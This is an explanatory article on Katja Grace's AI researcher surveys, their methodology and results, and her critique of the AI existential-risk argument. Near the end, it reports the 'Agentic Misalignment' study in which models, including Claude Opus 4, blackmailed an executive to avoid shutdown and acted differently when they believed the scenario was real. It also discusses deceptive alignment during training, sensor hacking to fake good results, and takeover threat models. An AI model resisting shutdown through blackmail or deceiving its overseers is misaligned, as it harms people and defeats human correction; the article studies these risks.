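# Katja Grace on surveying AI researchers and the case for slowing AI

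## Katja Grace, AI Impacts and how the surveys are made

Katja Grace studies how artificial intelligence may develop and how it may affect people. She is the lead researcher at AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California. The group is best known for large surveys in which AI researchers estimate when machines will match people at every kind of work and how likely AI is to end in catastrophe. Grace founded it in 2014 with Paul Christiano, who later moved to the Alignment Research Center. By its own account, AI Impacts grew out of an experiment in ranking charitable causes through structured argument and repeated discussion, then turned to the risks of AI.

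Grace also writes on her blogs, Meteuphoric and World Spirit Sock Puppet. In 2022 she published two long essays, one on gaps in the standard argument that AI threatens human survival and one arguing that slowing AI deserves serious thought. In *Katja Grace*, a 2024 TIME profile, she said that she does not enjoy running the surveys, but that without them people would probably be more wrong about what AI researchers think. She said that anyone who listened only to "the loudest five AI researchers on Twitter" would get quite a different picture.

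### Three definitions

AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Most of the argument about the survey depends on three terms.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. A future in which everyone lives but machines permanently hold all the power would also count.

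High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when people could build machines that do any occupation's work to a higher standard than humans and at a lower cost. Both definitions exclude anything for which being human is an inherent advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

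On these definitions, the two events should come at about the same time. A surgeon's job, for example, consists of tasks such as reading scans, deciding whether to operate, cutting, stitching, explaining the result to the family, and fitting all of this into a working day. Once machines do all of these tasks better and more cheaply, a hospital would need a person only for the parts of the job that the definition sets aside. The same goes for plumbers and judges. So HLMI seems to entail FAOL, yet respondents' dates for them are decades apart.

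### From conference papers to 2,778 answers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 round in the most detail. That round is the largest with published results. The team began with people who had published in 2022 at the leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), two broader AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI), or in the journal JMLR. This gave about 21,800 names, and the team found email addresses for 20,066 of them.

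AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a test of whether payment would raise the response rate. Before inviting everyone, the team sent early invitations to two random groups of 1,003 people, offering payment to only one. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50, or an equivalent gift to charity, for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes. The team sent an announcement before the invitation and several reminders after it. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, though it named some of the authors and linked to earlier rounds.

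Of the 20,066 messages, 1,607 bounced or failed. That left 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, which is 15%.

| Round | Venues | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML (a random half of the authors) | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | Results still unpublished in October 2025 | – | – |

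The figures for the 2016 survey come from its paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which Grace and four co-authors published in 2018.

To keep the survey short, the software gives each respondent a random subset of the questions, and most questions reach between 5% and 50% of respondents. In 2023 the team had 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Each person also estimated when AI would reach four of 39 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. Because the assignment is random, the people who get each question are a fair sample of everyone who took part. Random assignment also lets the team word a question differently for different people and see whether the wording changes the answers.

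### How answers become a forecast

Each timing question yields three pairs of a number of years and a probability. For HLMI, half the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person keeps the same format throughout.

Suppose an invented respondent, Ana, gets the second format and answers 20%, 50% and 85%. Three points say nothing directly about year 5 or year 30, so the analysts fit a smooth curve through them. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero today and climb towards 100%, with one number (the shape) setting the form of the climb and another (the scale) stretching it over time. For a shape of 2 and a scale of *s* years, the chance that HLMI has arrived by year *t* is

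P(*t*) = 1 − (1 + *t*/*s*) × e^(−*t*/*s*)

With *s* = 12, this gives 20.3%, 49.6% and 84.5% at Ana's three dates, within half a percentage point of her answers. It also gives about 7% by year 5 and 71% by year 30, two dates she was not asked about.

A sceptic, Ben, answers 1%, 5% and 15%. A curve with the same shape and a scale of 58 years fits his answers about as well, and it reaches 50% in year 97. The analysts combine the two curves by averaging them year by year. At year 40 Ana is at 85% and Ben at 15%, so the average is 50% and the pair's forecast is "a 50% chance within 40 years," which neither of them believes. Ana's curve reaches 50% in year 20, and the midpoint between her date and Ben's is about year 59. The published dates for HLMI and FAOL come from the same procedure with hundreds or thousands of curves, so they describe an averaged curve, not the view of a typical respondent.

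The analysts first clean the data by dropping answers in which the probability falls over time, which is impossible, and recording "never" as 100 million years.

Respondents answer the questions about catastrophe with a probability, so no curve is needed. The figure most often quoted is the median, the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. In 2023 the median was 5% on most versions of the question.

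### Do worried researchers answer more often?

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. If researchers who fear AI were more likely to respond than those who don't, the survey's median would overstate how much the field fears AI. Statisticians call this non-response bias.

Critics can point to researchers who declined the survey or regretted taking it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said that he read the questions and declined. He thought many were written from the standpoint of an "AI-doomer," and some required respondents to assume that HLMI will one day exist, which not every researcher accepts. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she does not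 usually do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected that the survey attracts junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard." She also objected that the six venues leave out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose authors might have other worries. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions called for speculation about extinction without naming any mechanism.

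These complaints stem from a suspicion about AI Impacts' funding. Some of its funders, including Open Philanthropy, support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and counts AI among the gravest threats to humanity. Researchers who know this may guess what the survey is about and decide whether to take part on that basis.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the worry that surveys of this kind over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve, which is the opposite of a bias towards alarm.

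Grace answered at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025. She argues that a 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey this size, citing an analysis of 199 surveys that implied a rate of about 10% for mailings to more than 20,000 people, and a recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues that got 4%. This is a fair defence of the fieldwork, but a survey with an ordinary response rate can still be biased, so her case depends mainly on her other arguments.

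Grace first considers people who start the survey and then quit or skip questions. If questions about extinction drove sceptics away, they should leave when they reach one, but hardly anyone does. In 2023, about 95% of those who answered any question reached the last page, and on average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

Grace then assumes the worst about the rest, that they were the least worried respondents. If 1,000 people start the survey and the 50 least worried leave early, the true median is the 500th person, counting up from the least worried. That person is 450th among the 950 who remain, or a little above the 47th percentile of the answers received; Grace puts it at 47.5. For the second question about extinction, which comes later, she assumes that the least worried 5% of those still present skip it as well. About 98 people are now missing from the bottom,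 and the true median is the 402nd of 902 answers, roughly the 45th percentile. The answer at both percentiles is still 5%, because so many respondents gave exactly that number, so quitting and skipping cannot have produced the headline figure.

This bound applies only to the 2023 survey, and only to people who answered at least one question. Grace and colleagues report that just 73% of respondents finished the 2022 survey. In 2023, another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. Grace points out that they could have seen three pages at most, and that only the third mentions extinction. Still, her worst-case bound fails if they are included. On the question that everyone received, about the long-run effects of HLMI, 58% of 2,704 answers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. That is about 1,560 people, slightly less than half of the 3,270 who opened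 the survey. If everyone who didn't answer the question thought the chance was lower, the median would fall below 5%. That assumption is extreme, and the median would stay at 5% or more if even one in seven of them put the chance that high.

The larger group is the people who never opened the survey. Here Grace relies on indirect evidence, the best of which comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% said "a great deal," which limits how many could be professional AI safety researchers, a group she agrees is probably over-represented. She then looks only at those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little," meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median for extinction or similar disempowerment is also 5%. These respondents are unlikely to have spent fifteen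 minutes on the survey out of commitment to AI safety, so the overall median cannot be due to people who did.

The team also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely than average to answer. Respondents who had studied there gave a higher median for extinction (10%), so the lower response rate would, if anything, lower the overall result. Mitchell's guess about seniority was partly right, since authors with over 1,000 citations answered at 69% of the base rate. But 59% of the highly cited respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, about the same share as among other respondents. The share fell below half only among those with 20 or more years in their field, at 48%.

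None of this measures the opinions of people who didn't respond. A researcher who finds the subject silly may have thought about it very little and deleted the email for that reason, so he would be missing from the low-thought group too. Across all 18,459 working addresses, the median stays at 5% or above only if at least about 49% of the people who gave no answer would have put the chance that high, compared with 58% of those who answered. A gap of about nine points would therefore be enough to bring the median below 5%, though not necessarily far below. In 2024 AI Impacts offered non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't responded. Twelve people out of tens of thousands used it, and two of them gave reasons related to their views on AI risk or on slowing AI.

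Grace concedes that some bias of this kind probably remains, though she finds it implausible that it changes the results much. She suggests the team could still test for it by paying some of the people invited much more than $50 and seeing whether the answers change as more of them reply. She also concedes that experts' predictions shift with the wording of the question and disagree so widely that most of them must be fairly inaccurate. And because the questions group extinction with other disasters, she says, nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, though she suspects the share may be low.

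## What AI researchers forecast, and what the numbers mean

AI Impacts has published the results of the 2024 round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought." Expected dates had already moved earlier in the 2023 round, which Grace and colleagues analysed in detail alongside those of 2022 and 2016.

### When machines will match people

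The best-known results of the survey are the years in which the averaged curves reach a 50% chance.

| Round | HLMI (all tasks) | FAOL (all occupations) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) seems to entail full automation of labor (FAOL), so by any given year FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI. Yet the 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and didn't give FAOL the same chance until 2116, with a 10% chance by 2037. Since Grace's team randomly assigned respondents to be asked about tasks (HLMI) or jobs (FAOL), the difference must come from the questions and not from the people. This is the strongest evidence in the survey against taking either date literally.

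Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told people to assume science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL question came at the end of a series about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, after respondents were asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date. Respondents may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions told them to consider feasibility alone.

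The timing questions show a second framing effect, which is a change in answers caused by a question's form rather than its substance. Respondents asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate.

They also estimated timelines a third way, by asking researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, then extending that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. However, this method covers one area at a time and doesn't account for any acceleration.

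Tom Adamczewski's December 2024 report for AI Impacts, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examines how much the results depend on the analysts' choices. He pooled the answers about tasks and occupations into a single forecast to prevent cherry-picking. He fitted more flexible curves, which pass exactly through each person's three points, and combined them by taking the median curve instead of the mean. If three people put the chance of HLMI by year 40 at 85%, 15% and 5%, for example, the mean is 35% and the median is 15%. The report also shows the spread of opinion, which a single date leaves out. On the pooled question, the middle half of respondents gave dates for a 50% chance ranging from about 2045 to after 2120. The post that announced the report, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, links to open-source code that anyone can use to repeat the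 analysis under other assumptions.

The change between rounds is better evidence than the dates, because the wording stayed nearly the same. The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and by 13 years in the next fourteen months, during which ChatGPT launched. The larger set of venues in 2023 does not explain the jump, because respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the only venues in the 2022 round, gave much the same answers as everyone else.

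The median respondent thought technological progress was unlikely to speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI (a 20% chance) but likely to do so within thirty (80%). For AI vastly better than people at every profession, the median chances were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

### The forecasts against events

Forecasts for some of the 39 narrower milestones can already be checked. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could reach it in less than a year if it chose to. In October 2023, respondents gave all but six at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. One milestone they expected by 2028 was building a payment-processing website from scratch. That forecast looks about right or slightly late, since as of late 2026 AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

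The forecasts for mathematics turned out very differently. Respondents gave AI an even chance of proving theorems publishable in top journals after 22 years, or in about 2045. They gave it the same chance of solving long-standing open problems after 27 years, or in about 2050. Their examples included the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar award. In November 2026 a proof found with AI settled one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. The same month, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s.

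A milestone that arrives early does not by itself refute a 50% date, because a forecaster who gives a 50% chance by year 27 should also give a small chance by year three. If a single curve of the kind fitted to Ana's answers reaches 50% in year 27, it is below 2% in year three. The averaged curve is wider, so its probability by year three would be somewhat higher. The two mathematical milestones rest on the same underlying advance, so they count as one large miss rather than two independent ones.

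Respondents also had the order wrong. They expected AI to be able to wire a new house in about 2040, five years before it could prove publishable theorems, but electricians still do the wiring. When asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, more respondents named one in the "Computer and Mathematical" category than in any other. AI researchers may know more about how hard their own work is than about how hard it is to wire a house.

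The field had not been steadily over-optimistic before this either. Respondents in the later rounds gave later dates for 15 of the 18 milestones that also appeared in 2016.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a range of forecasts against AI progress over the previous 18 months and also found that AI experts had underestimated it. Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated it even more, while the heads of AI companies had overestimated it only slightly.

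None of this settles when HLMI will arrive, because HLMI requires machines to do every task, including the wiring. It does show that the 2047 date reflects opinion in 2023, and more recent forecasts differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute runs monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel's median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The panel also considered scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. On average, the experts predicted that 23% of panellists would judge the rapid scenario closest to the truth. The institute first presented such figures as the probability of each scenario, but changed its wording after readers pointed out that panellists had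 predicted one another's judgments.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast much faster progress in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than swap the AI for the best human team in the world. Their evidence is an outside estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI is helping with the work. They are a few forecasters using their own model and do not represent the field. Still, the 2023 survey respondents did not expect an even chance of AI writing a high-quality machine-learning paper until about 2042, a date that is hard to reconcile with research already moving at this pace.

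### How likely is catastrophe?

In 2023 Grace's team asked about catastrophe in four ways. They asked everyone to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)." Each person was also meant to get one of three more direct questions about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species."

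| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome of HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports means of 9% for the first question and 16.2% for the second, both higher than the medians. Suppose five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%. If the person who answered 60% had answered 15% instead, the mean would fall to 7.2% and the median would still be 5%. So "the typical researcher says 5%" and "researchers say 16% on average" can both be accurate, but the second figure depends heavily on a minority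 who are very worried.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. Many respondents seem to have been very uncertain. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the median for an extremely good one fell from 20% to 10% after 2016. The mean for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, even though respondents in 2023 expected HLMI much sooner.

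The team asked researchers how much concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely." But 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016.

### Does 5% mean 5%?

Tim van Erven, the Amsterdam researcher who regretted taking part, told Scientific American that the scenarios did not make clear what the imagined AI could do or when. He called such vague notions dangerous because they act as a "smokescreen" that draws attention away from more urgent problems. Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should find out, though not to the exclusion of everything else.

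Her survey did cover the urgent problems. Respondents rated eleven scenarios for the next thirty years, and the largest share, 86%, thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people and 71% for worsening economic inequality. Van Erven's complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. One version of the extinction question includes a time limit, and another specifies a cause, loss of control, though only in outline. Extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet respondents gave it a median of 10%, twice the 5% they gave the broader question. A plausible explanation is that naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

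A 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger framing effect. They asked college graduates about the risk from AI in two formats. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Others gave odds of "1 in X" after seeing the odds of some rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and their median was about 750,000 times lower, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. That is roughly 1 in 15 million. When answering in percentages, someone who means "very unlikely" may write 1 or 5 without thinking much about smaller numbers. The second format isn't neutral either, because the lightning examples pull answers towards tiny numbers.

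Grace and colleagues discuss this result and accept that something similar could affect their respondents. They give two reasons to expect a smaller effect. AI researchers have quantitative training, and respondents who had thought more about the risks of AI, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave higher estimates of an extremely bad outcome. The second reason is weak, since people who fear a risk tend to think about it more. Nobody can say how far the 5% would fall until someone gives AI researchers both formats. Grace and colleagues also point out that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate. Averaging helps when people err in different directions, but it doesn't remove the bias when a question pushes everyone's answers the same way.

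Still, experts outside the survey have given numbers of the same order. Karger and colleagues also asked several groups of forecasters a narrower question, how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. In a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS and ICML authors gave a median 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. The superforecasters' lower figure deserves some weight because of their record, though Todd's scoring suggests that their record on AI has lately been poor.

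Part of the difference may come from what people were estimating, since ESPAI's direct questions count permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. A headline that reports the result as "a 5% chance that AI kills everyone" therefore wrongly leaves out disempowerment.

### Why other surveys sound so different

Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and only 3% named existential risk as their single main worry about AI. The survey, which was out as a preprint by April 2025, seems at first to contradict Grace's. Respondents answered in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models arrived, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025).

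The two surveys measure different things. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe in the long run, and that convincing fake videos are nearly certain next year, can reasonably name the videos as their main worry. Grace's respondents also put misinformation at the top of their list of concerns. A question that allows one answer records only each person's top concern, so a risk that everyone ranked second would score zero. O'Donovan's result is therefore good evidence that extinction does not dominate researchers' thinking about AI, but we can infer little from it about how probable they think extinction is.

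People who work on the risk give far higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, surveyed before a summit on the subject, gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Audiences who choose to hear about the risk can be more worried still. At a public event at Harvard, the median answer to a question adapted from ESPAI was between 40% and 60% before the talks began. The safety leaders have studied the arguments more closely than the typical conference author, which is a reason to take their estimate seriously. But they also entered the field because they found those arguments convincing, so their agreement is weak evidence that the arguments are sound.

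## The argument that AI threatens human survival, and the gaps Grace finds in it

The reasons behind the safety leaders' high estimates can be examined directly. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, wrote down the argument she had met in countless conversations with people worried about AI, then listed the holes she saw in it. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) By superhuman AI she means systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. The argument has three premises:

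1. Any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed, meaning that it selects its actions because they lead to some outcome.
2. The outcomes such systems want will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe.
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they could take control of it from humans.

Grace lists several reasons to believe the first premise. Goal-directed systems are useful because their owners can give them an objective and leave the planning to them. Training may also produce them by accident. And a system with inconsistent preferences has a reason to fix them. For example, someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with. Such "coherence arguments" are a reason to expect a partly goal-directed system to become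 more so over time.

As for the second premise, nobody knows how to specify a goal that captures what people want, and a goal that is slightly wrong may be disastrous. Harmful goals are easy to find and can be profitable for a while. An AI that only maximizes a company's revenue could earn a great deal before it had enough influence to hurt everyone else. Even if developers find a good goal, they have no reliable way to put it into a system. Under the third premise, AI might destroy humanity quickly, perhaps after improving itself in a rapid cycle (an "intelligence explosion"), or it might gradually accumulate money and power because it makes better decisions than people do.

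People still make this argument. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) defend nearly the same premises for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. They conclude that extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Grace thinks it is reasonable to worry about the risk, but she does not see how the premises could support that much confidence. She presents her objections as gaps that someone may be able to fill.

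### What counts as goal-directed?

In the strict sense, a goal-directed system is a utility maximizer. It gives every outcome a number and always takes the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average, weighted by how likely each one is. Such a system has a use for almost any resource, which brings it into conflict with others even when their aims look compatible. In her 2023 talk *Will AI end everything*, Grace imagines two people planning a party. One wants as many cupcakes as possible and the other wants really good music. A party can have both, but if they have only $200, any money they spend on cupcakes is no longer available for music.

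The second premise relies on this strict sense, because relentless maximizing makes so many goals dangerous. Grace argues that the reasons given for the first premise may support only a looser one. She describes a household robot that runs on a huge number of if-then rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north." The rules could keep a house tidy without the robot ever looking for a new way to tidy it. At the other extreme is a thermostat that buys research and builds a mining empire to hold a room at 68 degrees.

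Buyers may want something in between. Someone who hires a wedding planner wants help with flowers and music, and does not want the planner to fix the family's problems so that the seating plan works better. If maximizers are as hard to control as the argument supposes, buyers have another reason to avoid them. The pressure towards coherence also doesn't have to produce a maximizer, because correcting one inconsistent preference can create another. Grace argues that these pressures have finite strength, and that nobody has measured whether they are strong enough to cause a disaster.

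Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answer Grace with an argument that doesn't rely on utility maximization. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective, regardless of its internal workings. The risk then depends on how hard the objective is. An AI can drive a car across town without doing anything strange. But if the objective is to prevent all diseases, which humanity has never managed, any system that succeeds must use methods people have not found, and many of those involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes objectives harder. For example, an election is harder to win when the other side also has a powerful AI placing its advertisements.

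This reply answers the household robot example, since that robot could never cure a disease, but it does not show that every hard objective is dangerous. Proving a theorem that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades is also hard, yet a system searching for a proof has little reason to manipulate anyone. The danger Jenner and Treutlein describe arises when success depends on influencing people or controlling resources, as it does in elections, business and war. Their definition also faces the conceptual and technical problems that *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) identifies in attempts to define goal-directedness by behavior. One difficulty, which Grace raises in her talk, is that many different values could produce the behavior developers see in training.

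Experiments on AI agents have the same problem. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In one scenario, the model learned from company emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and several competitors' models did so in about 80% or more. Nobody had told the models to protect themselves, so the experiment shows that agents can find harmful means without prompting. However, the scenario left them few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive much more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was a test. Either a loosely goal-directed system that reacts to context or a determined maximizer that is careful when watched might behave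 this way.

In one of Grace's scenarios, most economic demand is for systems such as the image generator DALL-E, which transform an input without trying to achieve anything in the world. That scenario looks less plausible now that companies sell agents that carry out a day's work on their own.

### How close do an AI's values have to be?

People's values differ, and Grace thinks that even one person could reach different conclusions after long reflection. She therefore pictures human values as a region rather than a single point. If an AI's values fell inside that region, letting it shape the future would be no worse, in expectation, than letting some other human do so. An AI could then be safe without being perfectly aligned, as long as the error was small enough.

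Grace argues from pictures of faces that the error could be small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had argued that value is fragile. If a description of human values left out boredom, the future it favored might be one perfect moment repeated again and again. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. A child drawing from memory may forget the nose, but an image generator trained on photographs almost never does. Likewise, someone writing down values from memory might forget boredom, but a system that learned values from many examples would be more likely to get many things slightly wrong.

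Jenner and Treutlein accept that slight errors everywhere do little harm. Let U be the value people place on an outcome and U′ the AI's learned version of it, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If *s* is the outcome the AI likes best and *b* is the one that is really best, then

U(*s*) ≥ U′(*s*) − ε ≥ U′(*b*) − ε ≥ U(*b*) − 2ε

On a 100-point scale, errors of at most one point therefore cost people at most two points.

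They worry about a learned version that is nearly perfect in ordinary cases and completely wrong in a few. Their example is an AI that hacks the sensors people use to check on it, so that everything looks fine. People who trust the sensors will rate this outcome highly, and training on their ratings will teach the AI to rate it highly too. Suppose an AI scores a thousand plans. It scores 999 of them correctly, all at 90 points or below, but gives 100 to hacking the sensors, which deserves zero. Its average error is only a tenth of a point, but it chooses to hack the sensors because that plan has the highest score.

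The same thing can happen with faces. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, objected that if you ask an AI for the most face-like image possible, the result doesn't look very human. Others answered that nobody uses image generators this way, and that a generator's most typical face looks normal. Both points are correct, because a system that imitates examples stays close to them, while one that searches for the highest score finds the flaws in the scoring. Jenner and Treutlein add that imitation alone won't produce superhuman performance, because there are no examples of it to copy. Today's leading models learn first from human writing and then from rewards for completing tasks, so Grace's analogy fits only part of their training.

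Grace also allows for one case in which the error could be enormous. A system with goals quite different from its developers' might recognize that it is in training and behave as they wish until they release it. In her talk she called this a pretty important argument that she did not understand very well. Her optimism about learned values depends on the argument being wrong or on developers being able to detect such systems.

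An AI with bad values may do limited damage if it cares only about the near future. Grace points out that someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game should not spend that time gathering resources to invest in better chess-playing. People rarely plan a century ahead, so they may have little reason to build machines that do. Jenner and Treutlein reply that goals spanning a few years are long enough to be dangerous if an AI could take over the world within a year. Grace has since noted another problem with the objection. After fifty years, the systems still accumulating resources would tend to be those with long-term goals. So the objection helps only if taking over is slow or difficult, contrary to the third premise.

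### Would superior intelligence be enough?

Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob has this advantage because millions of people have built up knowledge and the institutions that let them work together. An AI somewhat smarter than any individual would therefore be no match for a whole society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant John von Neumann working on it.

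She also thinks the usual comparison between AI and humans is unfair to humans, because people will have advanced AI tools. AI agents might still be faster at brief tasks, but on a large project the time a person spends turning to a tool hardly matters. Employers may prefer people with tools anyway if they can't tell what an agent's goals are. And if an AI's owner collects its earnings, being good at its job doesn't make the AI rich. Finally, taking over the world would take a lot of resources. Grace wanted a green card, and says that being smarter would have helped her find a quicker way to get one but wouldn't have given her a reason to seize power.

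Jenner and Treutlein reply that Grace uses the wrong threshold. They argue that developers will keep building systems more capable than ones somewhat smarter than a single person, and that at some point AI will be able to overpower humanity. Other readers pointed out that AIs can also copy themselves and form societies, and Grace herself guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and coordinating. Humans and AI may be evenly matched only briefly, as they were in Go. Bensinger and colleagues note that within a year AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best.

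Restated this way, the argument isn't defeated by most of Grace's points about individual intelligence, which become reasons to expect a slower takeover. The difference in speed could still matter a great deal. One reader objected that the level of ability an AI would need to take over keeps rising, because people will get better at controlling AI and can use some systems to police others. A modern soldier is far more powerful than an ancient one, but no single soldier can conquer the world. One author conceded that the response hadn't dealt with this well, then described another danger, that humans might own the whole economy on paper while finding it harder and harder to get what they want from it.

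Some people expect a powerful AI to have no use for humans because "we don't trade with ants." In a 2023 essay of that name, Grace argues that ants could do a lot that people would pay for, such as cleaning inside pipes or keeping other insects off crops. She says we don't trade with them mainly because we can't talk to them, whereas AI systems can talk to us. This is a good answer to the analogy, but being able to trade would give people only limited protection. The stronger party has reason to trade only while it costs less than taking what it wants, and an AI that could do every job more cheaply might offer wages too low to live on.

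### The comparison with corporations

Grace's broadest objection is that the argument proves too much, because most of it still seems to work if we replace "AI system" with "corporation." Corporations pursue goals, those goals differ from what people generally want, and a large company can do things no individual can. Yet few people think corporations will end humanity. Perhaps corporations are safe because they consist of people, or because they are not smart or coherent enough. If so, Grace says, the argument about AI has to include that difference.

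Jenner and Treutlein argue that corporations, unlike AI systems, have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity, because each contains a small share of the world's people and those people coordinate imperfectly. A commenter in the forum thread *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* adds that employees' interests conflict more as a company grows, that staff can stop it from going too far, and that large conspiracies leak. These differences are enough to defeat the analogy between corporations and AI. But relying on them replaces a general claim about intelligence and goals with a more specific one, that AI systems will grow in power and cooperate with one another in ways that groups of humans cannot. That claim needs its own evidence. These safeguards also all depend on companies being staffed by people, so a company that replaced its staff with AI agents would lose them.

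### How likely Grace thinks catastrophe is

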